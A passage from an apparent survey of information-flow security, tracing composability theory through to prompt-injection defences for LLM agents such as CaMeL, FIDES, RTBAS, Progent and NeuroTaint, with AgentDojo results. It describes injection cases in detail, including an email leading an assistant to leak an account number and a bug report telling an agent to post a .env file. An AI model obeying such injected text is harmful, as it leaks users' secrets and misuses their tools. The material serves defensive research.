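2. Suppose σ₁ ≈ σ₂, and the inputs β₁ can take the component from σ₁ to σ₁′. Then any equivalent inputs β₂ can take it from σ₂ to some state σ₂′ with σ₂′ ≈ σ₁′.
3. Suppose σ₁ ≈ σ₂, and the component can produce the outputs γ₁ while moving from σ₁ to σ₁′. Then from σ₂ it can produce some equivalent outputs γ₂ and reach a state σ₂′ with σ₂′ ≈ σ₁′.

States that look alike to the public must keep looking alike. A sequence of purely secret inputs is equivalent to no input, so it must leave the component in a state equivalent to the one it started in. System B fails this test. A secret message changes its count from even to odd, so those two states would have to be equivalent, but they lead to different public reports after the stop signal.

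The first condition removes another source of information. If a component sometimes refuses an input, whoever sent it learns something about the component's state.

The proof that restrictiveness composes considers one event at a time. A state of the whole system is a pair of states, one from each component. If the first component produces an output, it could have produced equivalent outputs from any equivalent state. Some of these may be inputs to the second component, which therefore receives equivalent inputs and moves to an equivalent state. The resulting pairs are again equivalent, so a public observer of the whole system cannot tell them apart. For the deterministic machines that Goguen and Meseguer studied, restrictiveness and noninterference are the same property.

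The theorem also covers unchecked programs if each follows rules like Bell and LaPadula's, receiving nothing from above its level and sending nothing below it. Even a Trojan horse, a malicious program disguised as a useful one, is harmless under those conditions.

The theorem covers only components that accept every input, so it does not apply to a mail server that rejects messages when its queue is full, even if the server is secure. The proof also assumes that components affect each other only through the messages in the model. Components that share memory need either a different version of the property, which Brackin and colleagues provide, or an extra process to manage the shared memory. If an extra process is used, someone has to show that it is secure and always replies.

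The two programs in the XOR example break the assumption about messages, because they share r without any message between them. An engineer could correct the model by making r an input to the masking program. If r is a secret input, it changes the program's public output. If r is a public input, the observer can use it to work out s. Either way, the masking program now fails on its own.

### Why properties of single runs compose more easily

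Many useful rules concern one run of a system at a time. "The fetch tool never contacts a server outside the approved list" is a safety property, a rule that some bad event never happens. A single run that contains the event violates it.

Such rules usually still hold when components are connected. Whatever a component does in a joint run, it could also have done alone. Connecting components can only rule out runs, because they have to agree on every message between them. If the fetch tool never contacts an unapproved server in any run of its own, it will not do so in a joint run either. If a rule holds only for certain inputs, a proof must also show that the other component supplies inputs of that kind. A theorem by Abadi and Lamport deals with assumptions like this about inputs.

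Secrecy is different because it depends on several runs. Suppose Alice's secret bit is 1 and a program publishes 0. Whether that run is secure depends on whether the program could also have published 0 if the bit had been 0.

*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) shows that no list of acceptable runs can define this kind of secrecy. A system that can produce any public output with any secret input is secure, so all its runs would have to be on the list. A second system could have only those runs in which the public output copies the secret input. All its runs would also be on the list, but it reveals the entire secret input.

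McCullough's systems are an example of this. When they are separate, A can report "odd" and B can report "even" without any message from outside. Once they are connected, those two runs can no longer occur together, because the systems would have different counts of the messages passed between them.

Implementing a secure design can make it insecure, just as connecting secure components can. A specification might say that a component publishes either 0 or 1, without saying how it chooses. A program that always publishes the secret bit meets that specification. A proof that the design keeps a secret therefore does not automatically apply to a correct implementation of it.

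### One-way and two-way connections

McLean mainly asked which ways of connecting components preserve which properties. He compared four properties, each requiring that certain changes to a possible run produce another possible run. The table shows whether the combined system has each property when both components have it.

| Property | What must be possible | One-way connection | Two-way connection |
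|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | The secret events of any run with the public events of any other | yes | yes |
| Noninference | Any run with all its secret events removed | yes | yes |
| Generalized noninterference | The secret inputs of any run with the public events of any other; secret outputs may change | yes | not in general |
| Generalized noninference | Any run with its secret inputs removed; secret outputs may change | yes | not in general |

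All four properties survive if two systems run side by side without exchanging anything. In a one-way connection, which McLean calls a cascade, one system's output is the other's input. A two-way connection adds feedback. Generalized noninterference survives a cascade, so McLean identified feedback as the cause of its failure in McCullough's work.

The properties that still hold when systems are connected in a feedback loop have drawbacks. Separability requires that public events not affect secret ones, so it rules out a system that records public activity in an audit file and sends that file to a secret output. Noninference rules out systems that produce secret output without secret input. It is also too weak, because it permits systems in which adding a secret input changes what the public sees.

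McLean worked out the size of the leak in another of McCullough's examples. Two systems each answer every secret message they receive with a secret message of their own. When a public cancel signal arrives, a system with no unanswered message may publish "nothing to cancel", and McLean assumes it does so half the time. If each system answers quickly enough, it never has an unanswered message when the signal arrives, so its public reports do not depend on the secret messages.

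When the two systems are connected, however, each answer is a new message to the other system. Once a secret message comes in from outside, the exchange never ends, so one system always has an unanswered message. McLean assumes that messages between them arrive instantly and that either system is equally likely to have the unanswered one.

| What the observer sees | No secret message | Secret message |
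|---|---|---|
| Neither system publishes "nothing to cancel" | 25% | 50% |
| Only the first does | 25% | 25% |
| Only the second does | 25% | 25% |
| Both do | 25% | 0% |

When a secret message is circulating, each system now publishes its report 25% of the time instead of 50%. A Trojan horse could use this difference to send about a sixth of a bit with each signal, although neither system leaked anything alone. Unlike in the XOR example, the observer needs only one system's output.

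The four properties in McLean's comparison depend only on which runs are possible, not on how likely they are. A program that publishes a secret bit correctly 99 times out of 100, and otherwise publishes its opposite, would satisfy generalized noninterference because both outputs are always possible. McLean studied such properties because they were popular and are simpler than probabilistic ones, but he did not argue for using them.

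### When two components can adjust together

Mantel (2002), in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, explained many of these results with a single lemma. He built the known properties from smaller requirements. Each requires that the same public events could still have followed if a secret event were deleted from a possible run or inserted into it. Deletion requirements prevent an observer from inferring that the secret event happened, and insertion requirements prevent the observer from inferring that it did not.

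The system may adjust other events to make the altered run possible. For example, when an extra secret message reaches A in McCullough's example, A can send one more message to keep its report the same. This becomes a problem when A and B are connected, because A's extra message goes to B. B may then have to adjust too, which may affect A.

Mantel's lemma combines a run of each component into a run of the whole, much as a zipper joins two sides. An event that is secret or public in the whole system must have the same status in the analysis of each component that takes part in it. No event may serve as an adjustment in both components. The lemma then applies in any of these situations:

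- **No effect on each other.** Neither component's adjustments involve events in the other.
- **Effects in one direction.** One component's adjustments reach the other, which can absorb extra secret events without any public change.
- **Effects in both directions.** Both components can absorb extra secret events, including ones that arrive immediately before certain public inputs. System B cannot do this.

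Under separability and noninference, adjustments in one component have no effect on other components, because both properties protect secret outputs as well as secret inputs and so prevent components from using either to make adjustments. Generalized noninterference survives a cascade because the effects go in one direction. Forward correctability, which Johnson and Thayer proposed in 1988, covers effects in both directions. It is weaker than restrictiveness but survives any connection that Mantel's model allows. Mantel found a still weaker property that also survives all these connections, and it makes proofs easier because there is less to verify.

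Designers can also change the connection instead of the components. Mantel describes results by Zakinthinos and Lee, who showed that generalized noninterference still holds under feedback if a delay holds the secret part of the feedback until after the next public event, or if every feedback loop contains at least three components.

Some components need little or no proof. A component that handles no secrets cannot leak any, and a component has no direct way to leak if no public observer can see its actions. Mantel shows that such components satisfy most of the properties automatically, although some properties also require them to accept every input. Verifiers can concentrate on components that handle both secret and public events. Like McLean's, these results ignore probabilities.

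### Universal composability

Cryptographers had a related problem because their early definitions of security considered only one execution of a protocol (a set of programs that several parties run together). On a real network, many executions run at once, and an attacker can use messages from one against another. Some natural protocols satisfy a standard definition when they run alone but fail when just two copies run at the same time.

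Ran Canetti developed a definition of security that accounts for everything else on the network, first in *A unified framework for analyzing security of protocols* (2000) and then in *Universally Composable Security* (2001), which he later revised. The definition compares the real protocol with an imaginary one in which a perfectly trusted party, which Canetti calls the ideal functionality, does the job. For private messages, the ideal functionality might take Alice's message, reveal only its length to the attacker, and deliver it to her bank. The description of the ideal functionality must include anything the real protocol is allowed to leak.

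The comparison involves three other programs:

- The **adversary** attacks the real protocol. It may control the network and some of the parties.
- The **simulator** takes the adversary's place in the ideal version, where it learns only what the ideal functionality gives it.
- The **environment** represents everything outside the protocol, including users and other protocols. It chooses the inputs, sees the outputs, and can communicate with the attacker at any time. At the end it outputs one bit, its guess about which version it has been dealing with.

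A protocol is secure in this sense if, for every adversary, there is a simulator that works against every environment. For each environment, the following difference must be negligible:

| Pr[environment outputs 1 with the real protocol and adversary] − Pr[environment outputs 1 with the ideal version and simulator] |

A difference is "negligible" if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the security parameter, such as key length, grows. All the programs must run in polynomial time, so the guarantee does not cover attackers with unlimited computing power. The simulator must be able to produce an equally convincing version of anything useful the adversary could learn from the real protocol, using only the permitted leakage.

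Canetti's definition differs from earlier ones mainly in letting the environment communicate freely during the protocol. Many older proofs let the simulator rewind the attacker and try again. Canetti's simulator cannot rewind the environment, just as nobody can take back a message that another protocol has already used.

Under his composition theorem, if a larger protocol is secure when it uses an ideal messaging service, it stays secure when engineers replace that service with a real messaging protocol that satisfies the definition. This also holds for many copies running at once. Any coordinated attack on the combined system corresponds to an attack on the larger protocol with ideal services, together with separate attacks on the individual copies.

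Canetti's basic model requires every program to have a unique identity and a declared list of the programs it may communicate with. Programs may not call one another in a circle, and copies of a protocol must keep their internal state separate. The basic theorem does not cover protocols that share a long-term key or random string, so engineers need later extensions for those. For example, a masking program that uses r as its key cannot rely on the basic theorem if another program publishes r.

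### Interfaces that nobody has fully specified

All these theorems require a complete description of how the components can affect one another. If the description omits a connection, the theorems give no guarantee about the real system, which may or may not be secure. McCullough's examples show that correct proofs about the separate parts may not be enough to prove the whole system secure, but they do not show that every unproved combination leaks.

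A specification could easily describe Alice's fetch tool as accepting a web address and returning a page, but leave out the outgoing request. An engineer could then prove that Alice's account number never reaches a stranger, even though the real tool sends it to one. A specification can also omit connections through shared disks, clocks and random numbers.

Mathematics cannot settle whether the description of a system is complete. Goguen and Meseguer divide the work into finding out what a community needs, stating those needs formally, modelling the system, and proving that the model meets them. Only the proof is purely mathematical. They also note that users may learn things outside the system, which the model is not meant to cover.

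Engineers can handle an unknown component more easily than an unknown connection between components. Under McCullough's theorem, they can still use a program whose behaviour they cannot predict, provided something outside it reliably prevents it from receiving data above its level or sending data to a lower one. A language model could be part of such a system without anyone proving how it behaves. But once it had read Alice's account number, a trusted component would have to check and release any reply it sent to a stranger, even a harmless one.

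## 2023 to 2025: labels and capabilities rebuilt around an untrusted model

Denning's compiler could trace information through a program because every assignment and condition is written in the code. A language model has no such statements to analyse. Any word in its context window can affect any word it produces, and an outside observer cannot reliably tell which context words affected a given output.

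The safe assumption is that every output depends on the whole input. The join rule then gives each output the strictest combination of all the labels in the context window. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how agents worsen label creep, a familiar problem in older label systems in which a single untrusted or confidential item restricts everything that comes after it. Suppose Alice's assistant reads the stranger's email, and Alice then asks it to send her account number to her bank. The email is irrelevant to her request but still in the context window, so the message gets the combined label of the number and the email, and the system refuses to send it even to the bank.

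Capabilities are harder to apply to an agent than to Hardy's compiler. The compiler's programmers knew which line of code wrote which file, so they could have kept the user's rights separate from the compiler's own. An agent's model chooses its tool calls from text, some of which strangers wrote. Withholding tools that a task does not need helps, but an attacker can still use an injection to misuse the remaining tools.

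From 2023 onwards, researchers kept untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions and used ordinary code to track information-flow labels.

### Early designs

The programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern in a blog post in 2023. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the pattern as dividing the work between two models. A planning model plans the task and calls the tools without reading untrusted text, which is left to a quarantined model that has no tools. The surrounding program stores untrusted content in variables. The planning model can pass these from tool to tool by name without seeing their contents, so an injected instruction can corrupt a summary but cannot start a tool call.

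*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) added labels and a proof. In its design, called f-secure, a planning model writes one structured step at a time and a rule-based executor carries it out. A security monitor shows the planning model only the user's request, the earlier steps and any results that come entirely from trusted sources. If a step reads an untrusted file, the planning model gets a reference it can pass to later steps, but not the contents. The labels must also follow data through tools. In one of the paper's examples, an agent appends an outside medical text to a clinic's own notes, and an injection in the outside text becomes part of the merged file.

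They prove that an attacker cannot influence the sequence of steps, a property they adapted from noninterference. Costa and colleagues object that the implementation still lets untrusted data affect plans through implicit flows.

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) separates apps instead of data. Assistants such as ChatGPT had begun to load third-party apps into one shared context, where a ride-sharing app could instruct the model to inflate a rival's fares. IsolateGPT gives each app its own model, and a central hub passes well-defined requests between apps with the user's permission. The added delay was less than 30% for about three-quarters of the test queries. However, an app that both reads and sends email still has both powers in one compartment, so this isolation does not stop an attacker from using an email to misuse the app that opens it.

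### CaMeL: a program written before the data arrives

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, developed the dual-LLM pattern into a system with its own interpreter. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe its parts and propose extensions for companies that want to use it. It works like this:

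1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It has not seen any untrusted data at this point.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program.
3. When the program needs to make sense of untrusted text, the quarantined model reads it and returns an answer in a required format.
4. Every value carries a record of where it came from and who may have access to it.
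5. Before each tool call, a policy function written for that tool checks the records of the arguments. If the check fails, the call does not run.

CaMeL calls these records "capabilities", but unlike Dennis and Van Horn's capabilities, they travel with data and restrict where it may go. This makes them closer to Denning's labels.

If Alice asks for a summary of her new email, the privileged model might write a program like this:

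```
email = read_latest_email()
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise this email", email)
show(summary)
```

The attacker's instruction to fetch a page reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot fetch anything. The program does not look up the account number, and nothing in the email can add a step that does. The attacker can still make the summary misleading.

A fixed program is not enough when the task itself involves sending something. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to send her account number to the address given in her latest email, which she believes is from her bank:

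```
email = read_latest_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Which address does it give?", email)
number = look_up_account_number()
send_message(to=address, body=number)
```

If the email is really from the attacker, running this program as written would send the attacker the number. The number's record allows only Alice and her bank to read it, and the address's record shows that it came from an email. A policy for the sending tool can prevent the leak by comparing the recipient with the permitted readers and stopping the call if there is no match.

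Programs can contain loops and conditions, but the privileged model has to write them in advance. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, note that a CaMeL plan cannot depend on what the tools return. If Alice asks her assistant to do whatever is on the to-do list in an email, the privileged model cannot write the program, because it has no access to the list.

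### FIDES: labels inside the agent's loop

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System) to keep the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses one tool call at a time and can change course. FIDES attaches labels to every message, tool call and result. The context window's label is the join of its messages' labels, and anything the model produces gets that label. A tool's result gets the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and the data the tool read. This scheme alone would cause label creep, so FIDES adds two ways to keep restrictive labels out of the context.

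Before FIDES adds a tool result to the context, it checks each part of the result. If a part would make the context label stricter, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can still see the trusted parts, such as dates and amounts in a list of payments. When the model uses a variable in a tool call, FIDES fills in the contents along with their label. FIDES can therefore treat a decision to send a message as trusted even when the text of the message is untrusted.

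**Constrained queries.** The planning model can ask a second model, which has no tools, a question about a variable. It can require a particular type of answer, such as yes or no, a choice from a list, or free text. The system enforces the type as the second model generates its answer, then stores the answer in a new variable. FIDES records the type in the label, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which is too little to contain an injected instruction. A policy can therefore accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted text. This is a form of endorsement that limits how much untrusted information is accepted.

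The planning model can also read a variable's contents. The context then takes on their label, which restricts what the agent may do next.

A policy engine outside the model checks each tool call. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies:

- **Trusted action:** a call with real consequences may go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced it. A less strict version lets chosen arguments, such as the text of a message, be untrusted.
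- **Permitted flow:** a call may send data out only if everyone who will receive it is allowed to read it.

For a tool that sends data out, a developer can require both policies or accept either one. Accepting either lets Alice deliberately share a private file with someone new because her request is trusted, but an injection cannot trigger the same release.

This is how FIDES would handle Alice's request for a summary:

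1. Her request is trusted and contains nothing secret, so the context starts with the least restrictive label.
2. The planning model calls the mail tool. The body of the email is untrusted, so FIDES hides it in a variable and the context label stays the same.
3. The planning model asks the second model to summarise the variable. The second model reads the attacker's line and may even repeat it, but it has no tools. Its answer goes into another variable.
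4. The agent returns the summary to Alice.

The planning model might mistakenly open the email itself, follow the attacker's instruction, look up the account number and try to fetch a web page with the number in its address. FIDES would still block the call. The call fails the trusted-action policy because the context is untrusted by then, and it fails the permitted-flow policy because the attacker isn't allowed to read the number.

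FIDES can also handle some tasks that depend on the email's contents. Suppose Alice requests a calendar entry if the email proposes a meeting. The planning model uses the second model to check for a proposal and reads only the yes or no. If the answer is yes, it has the second model extract the details into a variable and passes that variable to the calendar tool. An attacker could still cause a false entry with a false time. The developer accepts that risk by allowing the yes or no to influence the call.

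FIDES controls explicit flows of data but not implicit ones, so someone who can observe which tools the agent calls may still learn something about a secret.

### What the designs achieved on AgentDojo

Most of these designs have been tested on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel agency and the messaging service Slack. The first version had 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or counting a day's appointments, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending a security code to a stranger. Pairing the tasks with the goals in each environment gave 629 security tests. The attacker's text appears where a stranger could realistically put it, such as in an email or a payment description. Ordinary code then checks the state of the simulated accounts to see whether the user's task and the attacker's goal succeeded, because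 a language model acting as judge might itself be misled by the injection.

The standard attack told the agent to complete the attacker's task before the user's. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o with no added defence, it succeeded in 47.7% of tests when it addressed the model and the user by their correct names, and in 23.7% when it named the wrong model. Attacks on the Slack environment reached a 92% success rate, possibly because attackers control much of what the tools return there. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed to complete the attacker's task even when they attempted it.

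A tool filter, a simple application of least privilege, greatly reduced attack success, to 7.5%. Before reading any data, the model chose the tools it would need for the user's request and lost access to the rest. The filter fails when the agent cannot know in advance which tools it will need. It also fails when the user's task requires the tools the attacker wants, which was the case in 17% of the tests.

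Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a basic agent, which reads everything directly, each with and without policy checks. These are the percentages of user tasks that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
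| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The second row shows how much label creep lowers task completion. Once the basic agent has read something untrusted, the checks block most of what it needs to do. Travel is the exception, because many of its tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data leaks. FIDES recovers some of the loss in the other three environments. Averaged over all four, completion falls from 84% for the unprotected agent to 42% with checks alone and 50% with FIDES.

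Without checks, 152 injections succeeded against the basic agent, 21 against FIDES and 20 against the tool filter. Hiding untrusted text is not enough if the planning model can choose to open it. With checks, Costa and colleagues counted no successful injections against any of their agents. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three against FIDES, but they rejected these after examining such cases by hand. In such cases, the scoring had counted calls that the checks blocked, actions that the policy allows, or attacks that only altered text. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, though attackers may still have had some influence.

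Some tasks fail because the policy works as intended. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES then blocks it from making a payment. In other cases, GPT-4o confused variable names or opened data it did not need. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, handled the variables better. With o1, FIDES with checks completed 16 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent with checks, compared with 8 points for GPT-4o. Both models are now old, and the improvement suggests that at least some of the lost tasks are due to the model rather than the labels.

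Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completes 67% of tasks. They do not say which model or which version of the CaMeL paper the figure comes from, so we cannot tell from it whether CaMeL completes more tasks than FIDES under the same conditions.

AgentDojo has also changed over time. Costa and colleagues used 36 attacker goals, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes more than 900 pairs of tasks and goals. Small differences between papers' results may come from changes in the benchmark rather than the defence.

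The designs also make systems slower and more expensive to run. Every question to a second model adds a call, and Costa and colleagues did not try to make FIDES efficient. Tallam and Miller estimate that CaMeL roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that a task in which the quarantined model reads ten emails could take more than ten seconds. They suggest reusing plans for common requests and replacing some model calls with ordinary code.

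### RTBAS and Progent

RTBAS, by Zhong and colleagues, addresses label creep by estimating which parts of the conversation matter for the model's next output. It joins the labels of only those parts and blanks out everything with a stricter label before the model runs. A wrong estimate can therefore cause a task to fail or an unnecessary request for confirmation, but it cannot let hidden data into the output. The estimate comes from either a second model or a small neural network trained on attention scores, which measure how strongly an output depends on each part of the input. On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. When there was no attack, task completion fell by 10% with the second model and 7.4% with the network. In the banking tests, the second model raised the average cost of a task from 1.5 to 3.2 US cents and the average time from 4.4 to 9.7 seconds.

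*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules instead of data labels. The rules specify which tools an agent may call and with which arguments, for example that it may send Slack messages only to Alice. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that decides logical questions exactly, checks each change. If the new rules allow nothing that the old ones forbade, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval, as 6% of changes did on AgentDojo.

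Progent reduced the attack success rate with GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the testers set it to approve every change to its rules. The initial rules alone reduced the rate to 2.5%, so nearly all the protection came from rules the model wrote before it read anything untrusted. When a person reviewed the rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

RTBAS and Progent leave different gaps. A Progent rule that allows any text to be sent to a public channel also allows a secret to be sent there. RTBAS would check the secret's label, but it needs someone to label the data, which Progent does not. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for protecting only tool calls and not the text the agent writes to its user. The paper also warns that a hostile tool result could lead the system to loosen its own rules. The solver check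 in the current version of Progent addresses this second problem if whoever approves the changes does so carefully.

### Labels, approvals and plans that depend on strangers

All designs that use labels assume that the labels are right. FIDES can treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, but Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the sender may have shared it more widely. In their tests, they marked as untrusted every field that at least one AgentDojo attack targets. This gave them a clear baseline, but a company protecting a real mailbox has no list of where attacks will appear. Their tests therefore measure how well FIDES enforces labels, not how well people assign them. Zhong and colleagues found a labelling failure in their own tests, where text labelled as trusted because the user wrote it contained a possible injection.

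CaMeL also requires someone to write a policy function for every tool. Tallam and Miller expect organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules, so they recommend a central set of reusable rules in a language designed for policies. They also question CaMeL's assumption that the user's request is safe, since an attacker might persuade an employee to paste in a harmful prompt. FIDES makes the same assumption.

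If a policy blocks something the user wants, the system can ask the user for confirmation. Zhong and colleagues tested this on 37 tasks involving private data, such as booking a flight with a stored credit card. RTBAS with a second model completed 40% of the tasks when the user refused every request and 83% when the user approved every request. But people who see too many requests may stop reading them and approve attacks as well.

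The most basic limit is that some tasks require untrusted data to determine the plan. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent must see tool results before choosing its actions. It must do so in about 5% of workspace tasks, 10% of travel tasks, and about 43% of banking and Slack tasks. A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, puts more weight on such tasks. According to *StepGuard* (2026), it includes longer tasks, plans that change along the way and helpful third-party instructions. An agent that ignores all third-party instructions would do badly on it.

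Keeping untrusted data out of the plan also does not prevent attacks that change the agent's answer. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a hotel listing with hidden text that makes the model recommend that hotel, even though the agent calls the right tools in the right order.

### Planning for fewer interruptions

Kolluri and colleagues, a group that includes most of the FIDES researchers, replied in 2026 that the usual comparisons are unfair to these designs. Commercial agents such as GitHub Copilot already ask people to approve consequential actions. A benchmark that compares a labelled agent working alone with an unprotected one implicitly gives the unprotected agent unlimited human approvals. They propose measuring how many approvals each agent needs:

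TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k approvals each ÷ all tasks

TCR@0 is the task completion rate (TCR) of an agent working on its own within the policy. A second measure totals the approvals needed for the tasks the agent completes.

They also built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES. The planning model in FIDES is not given the policies, so it may open a variable unnecessarily and then need approval for its next action. Prudentia gives the model the labels and policies, and requires it to justify opening a variable and list the calls it intends to make afterwards.

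Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse data rather than approve actions. If a trustworthy email contains ten jobs that each need a consequential tool call, the user can mark the email as trusted once instead of approving ten tool calls. The researchers deliberately left out an equivalent for declassification, because whether it is right to reveal private data usually depends on the action.

On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, a basic agent that needed approval for every consequential call completed 24.3% of tasks without approvals. With labels and checks added, it completed 35.5%, while FIDES completed 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%. The basic agent needed 48.2 approvals in total for the tasks it completed, compared with 32.4 for the basic agent with labels and 18.8 for FIDES. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES 36.8, although FIDES completed slightly more tasks (75.7%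 against 73.2%).

Prudentia needed no approvals on WASP, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, and no attacks succeeded. Attacks on the basic agent succeeded in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website. However, WASP tasks are the easiest kind for this design because they consist of posting a comment or voting for a post, so the agent never has to read untrusted text to decide what to do.

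These measurements assume that a person approves every legitimate action and stops every injected one. Endorsement makes that assumption more important, because if Alice endorses an email without noticing a hidden line in it, the agent can follow that line without asking her again. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the approval screen to future work, but suggest showing the data's source and labels.

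### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft has added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature for the programming language Python. Microsoft's documentation illustrates it with an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub, a website where programmers share code:

1. An attacker submits a public bug report. At the end is a request to read a file called .env, where programmers often keep passwords, and to post its contents as a comment.
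2. The agent reads the report, and the framework marks the context as untrusted.
3. The injection fools the model, which reads the file. The file is private, so the context is now both untrusted and private.
4. The model tries to post the comment. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the call or asks the user to approve it.

The example turns off hidden variables to show the check working. By default, the framework also hides the bug report from the main model.

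If a developer does not label a tool's output, the framework treats it as untrusted but public. Microsoft's description of this default as failing closed is true only for integrity. In the example, the file's private label stops the comment. If the developer forgot that label, the framework would treat the file as public, and the same rule would no longer stop its contents from appearing on the website.

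Microsoft lists other limitations. Once an untrusted bug report enters the context, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer removes the report, so label creep can return when hidden variables are off. Each approval request covers one tool call and gives the user little explanation. The second model can answer only one question at a time and cannot hold a longer exchange.

Microsoft has also worked with GitHub to send labels between agents and tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting them. GitHub's command-line coding assistant has an experimental setting that tracks these labels, but it enforces policies for only some of GitHub's own tools. A sample policy for Microsoft's Teams chat service shows how approval requests could become more informative. If an untrusted context leads the agent to send a message, the policy looks up the channel's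 members and identifies anyone not already allowed to read the content.

Under GitHub's labels, content from a public repository, or code collection, is public and untrusted, while content from a private one is private and trusted. These labels would stop an attack like the one in the bug report, but if someone placed an injection in a private repository, it would be labeled trusted.

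## 2026: what labels lose inside an agent, and what has been proved

A label can be wrong from the start, like the trusted label on an injection in a private repository. A correct label can also become inaccurate as the agent works with the data.

### How labels come loose

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, give three examples from tests on open-source agent frameworks.

In the first, a research agent reads a web page with a hidden request to paraphrase a confidential patient note in its report. The report describes the patient's cancer and treatment without repeating the note's wording, so a system that looks for copied text finds nothing. Giving the report the label of the whole context catches the disclosure but causes label creep.

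In the second, a poisoned search result contains an instruction for the agent to submit all its results to an outside server before running any code. The agent then calls an upload tool instead of its usual code tool. The attacker's text determines which tool the agent uses, but most of what the agent uploads is its own research.

In the third, an agent saves a confidential sales forecast to its long-term memory. Three days later, in a new session, it retrieves the forecast and puts it in a report. If the system kept the label only while the first session was running, the forecast has no label when the agent retrieves it.

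Long conversations create a fourth problem. When a conversation approaches the model's length limit, the harness (the program that runs the agent) has a model summarise the earlier turns, a step called compaction. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the harness inserted the summary as a message from the user, which gives text from documents, tools and attackers the same standing as the user's own words.

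### NeuroTaint: tracing data after the run

Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint to find such flows in the record of a finished run. It works like this:

1. It builds a graph of the agent's tool calls and notes which ones brought in outside content. When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint saves the labels with it, so they survive into later sessions.
2. For each sensitive call, such as sending an email, it compares the call's arguments with the outside content that could have reached it. It looks for planted markers, overlapping text and similar meaning, first in whole documents and then in smaller chunks.
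3. If nothing matches, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call if the outside content had been something neutral, such as "No relevant information found."

They tested it on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, outside content is meant to reach or influence a sensitive call. They compared it with a baseline, modelled on FIDES, that mostly looked for a path from a labelled source to a labelled tool.

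| Scenario | Number | NeuroTaint flagged | FIDES baseline flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Text paraphrased over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Influence on a decision only | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Flow between sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Other flows | 28 | 27 | 10 |
| No flow, but both a source and a sensitive call | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| No flow, but similar topics | 14 | 14 | 9 |
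| Other scenarios without a flow | 46 | 1 | 3 |

NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the flows overall, and 92.1% of its alarms were correct. The baseline found 54%, and 50.5% of its alarms were correct. NeuroTaint's weakness is text on a similar topic, where it raised a false alarm every time.

The baseline's score probably understates what FIDES can do. The baseline flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, which account for 40 of its 92 misses. All the frameworks use the same scenario templates, so this looks more like a problem connecting the baseline to those frameworks than a weakness of labels. In Costa and colleagues' published design, reading the poisoned search result would also make the context untrusted, and the upload would then fail the trusted-action policy.

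NeuroTaint's own score may be somewhat inflated. It used a stricter similarity threshold, 0.95 instead of the usual 0.60, for what Cai and colleagues call "safe-control policies". If those policies cover the scenarios without a flow, as the name suggests, the stricter threshold suppressed alarms in cases where any alarm would be wrong.

The two systems also do different jobs. FIDES must decide whether to block a call before it runs, and it treats everything in the context as a possible influence on that call. This causes many false alarms, but it is a safe assumption for a system that blocks actions. NeuroTaint adds about a quarter of a second per run, but it reports a leaked email only after the agent has sent it. It also relies on similarity scores and a model's estimate of what would have happened, so it offers no guarantee. The results show that a path from a source to a tool is poor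 evidence that data flowed along it. They don't show that NeuroTaint would prevent more attacks, and the two systems scored almost the same on InjecAgent, an older benchmark of unsafe agent behaviour.

### Summaries in the user's place

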